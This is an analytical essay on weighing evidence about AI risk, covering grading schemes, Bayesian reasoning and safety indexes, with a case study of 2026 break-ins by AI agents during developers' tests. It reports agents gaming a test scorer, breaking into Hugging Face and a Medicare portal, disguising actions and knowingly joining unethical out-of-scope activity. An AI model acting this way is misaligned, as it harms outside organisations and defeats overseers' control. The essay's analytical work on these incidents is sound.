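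The code works best for an informant whose reports an officer can check over several years. A single letter suits an AI developer poorly because the developer's reliability depends on the subject. OpenAI, for example, deserves more trust when it counts users at risk than when it measures its own improvement. Reports of new behaviour are also hard to grade. The manual rates a claim 5, or improbable, if it is illogical and contradicts other information. In 2023 many analysts would have given a 5 to a report that an AI agent had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, yet AISI documented an agent doing this in 2026.

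### GRADE

Medical researchers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate all the evidence on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

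- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict
- people, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too few data for a precise answer
- signs that unwelcome results went unpublished

They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

The trial of laboratory novices by Hong and colleagues would start at high certainty. Its main result had a very wide margin of error, so a reviewer could reasonably lower the rating two levels for imprecision, to low certainty about the effect of mid-2025 models. A reviewer asking about the models of October 2026 would lower it another level, to very low, because the participants used earlier models.

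GRADE rates estimates of an effect, so it has no suitable grade for evidence that something can happen at all, such as one well-documented attack by an AI agent. It also has no obvious starting level for benchmarks. They resemble laboratory measurements such as cholesterol, which matter to a patient only if they predict illness.

### The confidence language of the UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels each finding in its reports. Under a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They can also state a probability in fixed words, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, but they normally do so only when their confidence is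 high.

This separation would have helped readers of the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues. They estimate an 82% chance that chatbot conversations became safer, which falls within "likely", but the estimate depends on one company's tests and on error ranges the researchers chose themselves. An IPCC author would probably leave out the probability and write that conversations became safer, with low or medium confidence.

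Agreement between sources is a weaker guide for AI than for climate science. Climate scientists can compare data from satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores, which different teams collect and which are prone to different errors. Ten papers about ChatGPT may agree because they all cite the same figure from OpenAI. AI findings also date faster. IPCC assessments take years, but a finding about a model can go out of date in months, so a confidence label for AI needs to include the date and the name of the model.

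Here is one reasonable set of grades for three pieces of evidence described earlier:

| Evidence | Admiralty code | GRADE | IPCC language |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's records of an agent trying to add malicious code to a public project | A1 | No suitable grade | Statement of fact |
| The trial's finding that mid-2025 models made no clear difference to novices | B2 | Low | Limited evidence, low confidence |
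| OpenAI's 65% cut in undesired replies about self-harm | B3 | Very low | Limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence |

The Admiralty code is the quickest of the three and suits a single report about an event. GRADE is more useful for judging a product's effect on people, and the IPCC's language is more useful for summarizing many studies. Mengesha and colleagues' evidence tiers, which range from direct measurement to abstention, serve a similar purpose for trends.

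### Why independence matters

The highest Admiralty grade requires independent confirmation, and the IPCC's guidance treats evidence as strongest when it comes from several independent lines. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability, shows how much depends on that word:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A newspaper then publishes a report that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Next, a researcher examines the original files and reaches the same conclusion, which is four times as likely if the claim is true.

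| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The newspaper's report (× 5) | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| The report and the independent check (× 4) | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The same, with a copy of the report counted as a second report (× 5) | 100 to 9 | 92% |

The last row mistakenly counts the copied story as new evidence. An outlet that copies the newspaper's story would publish it whether or not the claim was true, so the copy should multiply the odds by 1 and leave the probability at 69%. Counting it as new evidence makes a claim with roughly a one-in-three chance of being false look almost settled. Without the researcher's check, the same mistake would raise the probability from 36% to 74%, more than the real check does. Circular reporting can therefore mislead even an analyst who does the arithmetic correctly.

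Many sources are only partly independent of each other. A second reporter might rewrite the first story but also ask the company for comment and get no denial. If the lack of a denial is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises from 69% to 77%.

Two sources are independent, in the sense the formula requires, if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the other. Sources can share mistakes without copying each other, as two models from the same company might. Two security companies can survey different customers and still have the same reason to exaggerate. An analyst can correct for most of this dependence by grouping sources that share an origin, a dataset or a strong interest, and giving each group only as much weight as its best source.

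Nobody has measured how much more often a newspaper reports true AI claims than false ones, so the multipliers are guesses. If the report and the check were each twice as likely when the claim was true as when it was false, together they would raise the claim's probability from 10% to only 31%. An analyst should try several values and shouldn't publish the result as if it were a measurement.

### When silence is evidence

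The same rule applies when a source contains nothing about an event. If the source would have recorded the event with probability d and never records events that didn't happen, the lack of a record multiplies the odds that the event happened by 1 − d. The table uses made-up values of d and starts from a 50% chance that the event happened.

| Event and source | Chance the source would have recorded it | Chance it happened, given silence |
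|---|---|---|
| A fatal robotaxi crash, in federal crash reports | 95% | 5% |
| A weakness in a safeguard, in a short red-team exercise | 50% | 33% |
| A lender's biased credit scoring, in a news-based database | 2% | 49% |

The lack of a crash report nearly rules out the crash, but the lack of a database entry barely changes the analyst's estimate. The lack of a report is similarly weak evidence for most harms that victims can't see or can't connect with AI. d is also lower for recent events, which may not have reached the source yet.

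A company's silence about its own product can be evidence of a problem. Suppose a developer publishes 90% of its good results on a standard safety test and 30% of its bad ones. If it ran the test but left the result out of the system card, a 50% chance of a bad result rises to about 88%. If the developer runs the test only half the time, regardless of what the result would be, the same omission raises the chance to just 61%. An analyst should therefore find out whether the company ran the test, perhaps from an earlier card or an outside tester, before treating the omission as evidence.

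### What developers, researchers and incident records leave out

Comparing several sources can show what each tends to omit. The MIT AI Risk Repository is useful for this because it collects risks that experts have foreseen, including ones that have never materialised. Its researchers took 967 risks from 43 published classifications and sorted them by cause and subject. An entry is not evidence that the risk has harmed anyone.

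In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the repository with incidents and with what developers write about their own models. They are a different team from the one that ran the NIST workshops. They started with 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Most are short notes, unlike the largest companies' system cards. Only 14% of the model cards had a risk-related section, and more than four-fifths of those sections were the site's blank template.

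The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into the repository's seven subject categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from AIID and kept the repository's own labels for its 967 risks.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' classifications | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content, and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
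| Malicious use, including fraud and disinformation campaigns | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mainly about biased output and technical faults, such as a model that handles long texts badly. Researchers focused much more on societal effects, such as inequality and the concentration of power. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups neglected fraud and manipulation, which made up 15% of the recorded incidents.

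That conclusion is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use accounts for only 4% of the risks developers list, compared with 22% of incidents, and their warnings could be too vague to help. One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" without mentioning that the faces could be used for fraud.

The researchers' 17% is only five percentage points below the incident figure, and people labelled the repository while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it labelled as malicious use 32 risks that people had put in other categories, which is 3.3% of the list. A similar bias in the incident labels could explain most of the gap. The gap for misinformation is larger and would probably remain after correcting for such a bias.

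The percentages also measure different things. A classification normally lists fraud once, however common its author thinks fraud is, while AIID can add a new entry for each scam that makes the news. Inequality grows slowly and seldom produces an event that a journalist can report, so the fact that only 4% of incidents involve social and economic harm doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it. The comparison is a good way to find subjects that a source neglects, but it can't show how much attention each one deserves.

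### What 1,331 incidents involving children suggest about benchmarks

An October 2026 study asks a similar question about safety tests. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly could have done. They took 1,143 from the OECD's AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID, and gave each one a single main cause:

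| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper use | 297 | 22% |
| A fault in the model or its technology | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

They argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, as three of their cases show. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a commercial app to make fake nude images of classmates. The girls pictured never used the app, so age checks on its users would not have protected them. The teenager whose mother sued Character.AI had spent months talking to its chatbot before he died. A test that scores one reply at a time can miss dependence that builds over hundreds of harmless-looking replies. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's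 error was ordinary, but the school had no procedure for a person to check the image before the police acted.

Jiao and colleagues ran no benchmarks, so they infer what benchmarks miss from the causes they assigned to incidents. The two coders agreed only moderately on those causes (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers call the results that depend on them provisional. The broad pattern is more reliable than that score suggests, because the coders had most trouble telling apart causes in the same row of the table. These were breaches of social norms and breaches of rules in the first row, and improper use and malicious use in the second. Coders would have to move 292 incidents, more than a third of the first row, to bring it level with model faults.

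The study's definitions are a bigger concern. Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the researchers classed this as a deployment problem rather than a model problem. But a benchmark that simulated a 13-year-old user could have caught it. Successful testing would also lower the number of model faults in the table, because faults that developers fix before release never become incidents. So the study gives good reasons to test whole products, long conversations and the procedures around a system, but it doesn't show that testing models achieves little.

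Because 86% of the incidents come from AIM, the study is also affected by that database's duplicates and its bias toward dramatic events. The researchers removed duplicates but warn that separate records may still describe related events. Sexual images and exploitation account for a third of the incidents, and the researchers say that slow harms such as emotional dependence are probably undercounted. They also note that every account comes from an adult intermediary, such as a journalist or a lawyer, rather than from the child.

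### Three monitors that combine sources

Several organisations combine public evidence for readers who have no time to do it themselves. Three of the best known use very different methods:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI Safety Index | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | International expert group led by Yoshua Bengio | Future of Life Institute | Concordia AI |
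| Subject | General-purpose AI | Nine companies | Models from 15 developers |
| Main evidence | Published research | Public documents and a company survey | Benchmark scores |
| Result | Written findings | Grades from A+ to F | A Risk Index for each of four dangers |
| Weights | None, since it ranks nobody | Reviewers choose within each domain; the six domains count equally | Combines capability and safety scores |
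| If a company discloses nothing | The text can describe the gap | Usually a low grade | Little effect on models that outsiders can test |

**The International AI Safety Report** is closest to the IPCC's approach. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, more than 100 experts wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises the science without recommending specific policies. A written summary can describe gaps in the evidence without scoring them. But the report focuses on general-purpose AI, which leaves out many narrower systems, such as credit-scoring models, and a document with so many contributors dates quickly. It came out on 3 February 2026, two months before Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

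The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, used a public leaderboard from April 2026 to choose companies with highly capable models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

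Reviewers set their own weights within a domain, so two of them can read the same evidence and give different grades, and outsiders cannot see why. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a C may mean that everyone chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. This discretion can also lead reviewers to treat companies unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all relaxed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

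*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes the opposite approach to a narrower subject. It scores the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria with fixed weights. The median developer scored about 18%, and one that adopted every leading practice of its rivals would score 54%. Fixed weights let a reader recalculate the score or change a weight and see how the score changes, but somebody still has to judge how much each criterion should count.

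Missing disclosure is the index's hardest problem. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is difficult to tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. All three got an F. The lack of reported retaliation is weak evidence in their favour, since staff at a company without a whistleblowing channel have few ways to make complaints that outsiders would hear about. But when a company gets an F because it disclosed little, readers can easily mistake the grade for a finding about its conduct.

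The Future of Life Institute also can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, even though its own index finds that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Analysts also need to weigh the institute's interests, since it says in a short summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy.

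Concordia AI's platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic AI risks, assesses models with tests rather than relying on promises. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and uses a Risk Index to track the danger in each area. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, but omits the formula and weights, which are in the full report.

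The report's main finding is that risks "have risen sharply", with increases over a year of 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the highest index that any model had reached so far, which cannot fall even if every new model is safer than the last. The report also describes the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk, and says that risk from several Chinese families rose and then fell in three of the four areas. The highest index is a fair measure of the worst model available to an attacker, but not of the typical model.

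Using the same tests for every company lets the platform compare a secretive company with an open one, but the results have all the weaknesses of benchmarks, including faulty questions and models that detect when they are being tested. The platform's loss-of-control category uses an honesty test as a warning sign, but a model that answers test questions honestly might still exceed its permissions when it works as an agent.

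Agreement among the three monitors counts for less than agreement among three independent sources. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Bengio, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and two of the index's seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj. The same meetings probably helped shape their views on which dangers matter most, though shared membership doesn't make any of their findings wrong and can't change a benchmark score.

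### One score or separate findings?

Much of the attention to the AI Safety Index went to the result that no company scored above a C+. That result depends on how scores are rounded. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, which is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3) on the American scale that the index uses. The grades in the results table are consistent with always rounding down. With ordinary rounding, Anthropic would have received a B−, and xAI, with 0.65, would have received a D− instead of an F. OpenAI's 2.28 also appears as a C in the table but as a C+ in the text. None of this affects the evidence about the companies.

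An overall score can also put companies in the wrong order for a particular purpose. Meta ranks fourth overall with 1.32 points and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, but in the domain for current harms, Alibaba Cloud has a C− and Meta a D−. A school choosing a chatbot might care most about current harms, and if it chose between the two by overall rank, it would pick the company with the worse grade in that domain. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, and finds the index more helpful for comparing how companies govern themselves.

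The same thing can happen in an index of risk. Suppose the index multiplies a model's capability by the share of harmful requests it accepts. A model with a capability of 80 that accepts 25% scores 20, and so does a model with a capability of 40 that accepts 50%. The first needs protection against the rare expert who gets past its safeguards, while the second needs better safeguards against all users.

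Separate findings keep such differences visible. On biology, for example, an analyst could replace one number with four statements, each with its own level of confidence:

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some 2025 models beat human experts on written tests about laboratory work | Concordia AI's benchmarks, and the comparison by Reed and colleagues | High |
| Many 2025 models answered harmful biology questions | Two of Concordia AI's benchmarks; on one, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions | Medium, because a company's other filters may block some answers |
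| Mid-2025 models helped novices to complete laboratory work | One trial with a very wide margin of error | Low |
| The newest models help novices more than the 2025 models did | No published trial; reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on its flagship model | Too little evidence to say |

A 38% rise in a biological Risk Index could lead readers to believe the last two statements as firmly as the first. The table shows that the evidence gets thinner as the questions get closer to actual harm, and that a new trial would be more useful than another written test.

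Labels have drawbacks too. Readers differ over what "medium" means, so a label needs a reason beside it. The assurance levels proposed for audits similarly specify how much access an auditor had. A page of findings is also harder to remember than a grade and puts less pressure on a company, so a campaigner may reasonably prefer the grade. A regulator or buyer who has to act on one danger needs the findings, and can get some of them from the index's domain grades and the evidence behind those grades.

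## What did each kind of source reveal about the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during internal tests. The companies, victims, outside investigators and journalists have all written about these events, so readers can compare how quickly and accurately each kind of source reported them.

The table covers three cases. Hugging Face is the site where developers share models and data. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent entered a portal that publishes statistics about it. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Dashes mark missing dates, and each delay is counted from the first day of the break-in.

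| | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From April | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Developer knew | – | 11 August | 20 July |
| Developer told the victim | – | 10 September | 20 July |
| Public learned of the break-in | 30 July | 24 September | 16 July |
| Public learned which developer was responsible | 30 July | 24 September | 21 July |
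| First public source | Anthropic | Australia's prime minister | Hugging Face |
| Delay before the victim heard from the developer | – | 84 days | 9 days |
| Delay before the public knew | 3 to 4 months | 98 days | 5 days |

### Why one case surfaced in days and the others in months

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice three days after the attack ended, before it knew who was responsible. In the other two cases, the public record depended on the developer noticing what its own agents had done.

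Australia's government apparently missed the Medicare breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an 84-day delay in disclosure. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, then took another 30 to send an email to a public inbox that researchers normally use to report possible vulnerabilities. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the 30 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54.

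Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that show delays in the Australian government as well. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and the public heard nine days after that.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If that review finds more break-ins, the count for late 2025 and early 2026 will rise because of the review, so analysts shouldn't compare it with counts for earlier periods that nobody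 has searched.

### What the victim could and couldn't know

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It based this on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company was well placed to describe what had happened on its own machines. It said it had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site.

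Hugging Face couldn't tell who was behind the attack and said it didn't know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI had been running its own models with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability.

For five days, the public evidence suggested that an unknown criminal was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, relied on the notice and described what "the attacker's agents" had done. That was a fair reading of the only source available, but readers would have had little reason to suspect that the breach came from a company's own test.

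Axios also reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions. That phrase comes from Hugging Face's notice, which also gave the lower figure of 17,000 events. The company later published a fuller reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its total of about 17,600 actions recovered from records. The true number could be higher, because some actions may have left no trace.

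### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its own models were the source, one day after it made the connection. It wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of an alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and nobody had yet linked it to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

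The July account also left out several earlier warnings, which OpenAI described in its technical report of 26 August:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
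- **5 July:** a second alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It shut down the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the missed warnings its main story, and CyberScoop stressed that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Both articles relied on OpenAI's report, so they don't independently confirm it. But OpenAI's statements about the missed warnings are admissions, so they are probably more reliable than the reassuring parts of the July account.

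OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. It first called it a "pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to go on sale. On 28 July it clarified that the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes don't mean public reporting failed, as long as the company dates its corrections and makes them openly. OpenAI dated this one, but anyone who had saved only the first version would still have thought the model was meant for release.

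### Scale: events, machines and agents

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on what the agents did and why.

| Account | Main evidence | Scale | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
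| Hugging Face, 16 July | Its own logs | More than 17,000 recorded events | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Early internal investigation | No total | To obtain the solutions to a test |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Internal records, with outside advisers validating key findings | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | To solve the test's tasks |
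| METR and Redwood, 26 August | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The figures for scale don't conflict, because each source counted what it could see. Hugging Face could see actions on its systems but not how many agents carried them out. The 17,600 recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. That is fairly low for an attack lasting several days, but some agents took part only briefly and Hugging Face could recover only part of the activity.

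The figure of 1,200 also needs context, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and most of them never used the main message board. Among the agents that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A reporter could therefore truthfully write either that a small minority of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face or that nearly all the agents in contact with one another did.

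The accounts also give different starting dates. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July. Hugging Face included an earlier stage, when the agents passed through other organisations' systems on their way to its own.

### Motive: stealing answers or fooling the scorer?

OpenAI wrote in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main purpose was instead to find information about an automated scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer that the test would accept, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a strong incentive to cheat.

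The second explanation has better support, because the investigators could read the agents' raw reasoning and messages. OpenAI wrote its first account a day after it discovered its role and called its findings preliminary. The two explanations overlap, since some agents did look for solutions and both purposes were aimed at passing the test. The difference still matters to developers, because hiding the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them, whereas removing impossible tasks might have prevented much of the cheating.

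The press made a more serious mistake about what the agents understood. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) used the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking" and suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the others. Fortune's article appeared four weeks before the investigators published their findings, and it should have left the matter open.

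### What access did the independent investigators have?

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To check how complete this set was, the visitors randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find who had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

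Their access had clear limits:

- They couldn't run the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, or search OpenAI's systems directly.
- OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. The effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response were out of scope, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.
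- They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Sources differ even on basic facts about the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation*, a short summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), both give the period as 7 to 13 July. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July but notes that nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

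There were more than a thousand transcripts of that length, too many for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments.

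Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies and that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have. The criticism is fair about what the report left out. However, the investigators were able to publish findings that contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive for the agents' behaviour, which is good evidence that they were independent within the agreed scope.

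### The Medicare accounts

Reports on the Medicare case differ more in how alarming they sound than in their facts. The headline of SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) named the whole insurance scheme as the target. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explained that the agent had entered a separate statistics portal, used mainly by academics and researchers. It quoted Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the impact was "relatively minor" and that the Medicare system itself was not compromised.

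A later news report also gave a higher number of breached websites. On the first day, Albanese said the agent might have interacted with three other sites. Marles then said those interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Twelve days later, The Straits Times still wrote that agents had breached several government websites. Without new evidence about the other three, an analyst should count one breach.

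What the agent saw is less clear. The government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files, while OpenAI says the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Reading a file's name is very different from reading its contents. TechRadar adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server, but what it wrote isn't public. The government's forensic investigation could settle these points with the portal's own records, which would be the first substantial evidence that doesn't come from OpenAI.

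### How databases and system cards handle such cases

The incident databases have different rules, so their counts of these events would differ widely. The Hugging Face attack should be one entry in the AI Incident Database, however many articles follow. The editors would have to decide whether to add a second entry for the activity in May, when agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials during unrelated work. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack.

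AIM's four-day window makes duplicates more likely. News about the Hugging Face attack came out at least five times: the company's own notice on 16 July, OpenAI's admission on 21 July, further details on 28 and 29 July, a conference talk on 5 August and the two reports on 26 August. If AIM's check for similar entries failed each time, it would record one attack as five incidents. Anthropic's three victims became public in a single announcement, so AIM could easily record them as one incident. AIM also works from the day's news, so it would probably place the Medicare breach in September, after the Hugging Face attack, although the breach happened three weeks earlier.

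System cards gave only indirect warning. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the company's break-ins, included the UK institute's finding on compromised safety research. The same month, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. These findings showed that the models might break rules during a test, but not that they would break into someone else's computer system to pass it.

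A larger problem is that system cards normally describe models at release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Straits Times reports that an unreleased model was also responsible for the Medicare breach, and Anadolu Agency lists an internal model among the three in Anthropic's case. Someone who read every system card would have known nothing about these models, which could already affect people outside the companies.

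### Three claims, graded

These grades use the Admiralty code and are a matter of judgment:

| Claim | Source | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | B2 | The investigators had transcripts from most of the agents, but an unreliable AI model did much of the analysis |
| The agents broke in mainly to get the test's answers | OpenAI, 21 July | C3, falling to C4 on 26 August | OpenAI's early explanation was plausible, but the agents' own reasoning mostly points to another purpose |
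| The agent in the Medicare portal accessed no patient records | OpenAI, September | C2 | OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the portal is for aggregated data and the government also believes no personal information was accessed |

OpenAI gets a C for claims about its own failures because its first account of the Hugging Face attack left out the missed warnings. Its claims about those warnings could reasonably get a B because OpenAI was admitting a fault.

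A good grade for one claim doesn't extend to the same person's other claims. One of the investigators also published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay that calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That is an informed opinion about the future, which the transcripts can't confirm.

### What would a careful reader have believed in early July?

On 6 July 2026, an analyst using only public sources would have known that AI agents sometimes cheated on tests, ignored instructions and hid what they had done. METR was already collecting such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after the attack, puts METR's total at 44, including cases in which agents broke out of test environments. A reasonable analyst would have called an agent breaking into an outside organisation a hazard that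 was plausible, perhaps even likely before long, but had no confirmed example from a leading developer's tests.

That conclusion would have been wrong. By then at least one of Anthropic's break-ins had happened, an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal, and other OpenAI agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had responded to its second internal alert the day before, and on 6 July it privately reported a security flaw to the maker of the software its agents had taken over.

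The lack of reports would have been only weak evidence that no break-in had taken place. Suppose that one in ten such break-ins becomes public within a month. An analyst who starts with a 50% chance that one took place in June should lower it only to about 47% after hearing nothing by early July. The Medicare breach took 98 days to become public, so even three months of silence would not have ruled it out.
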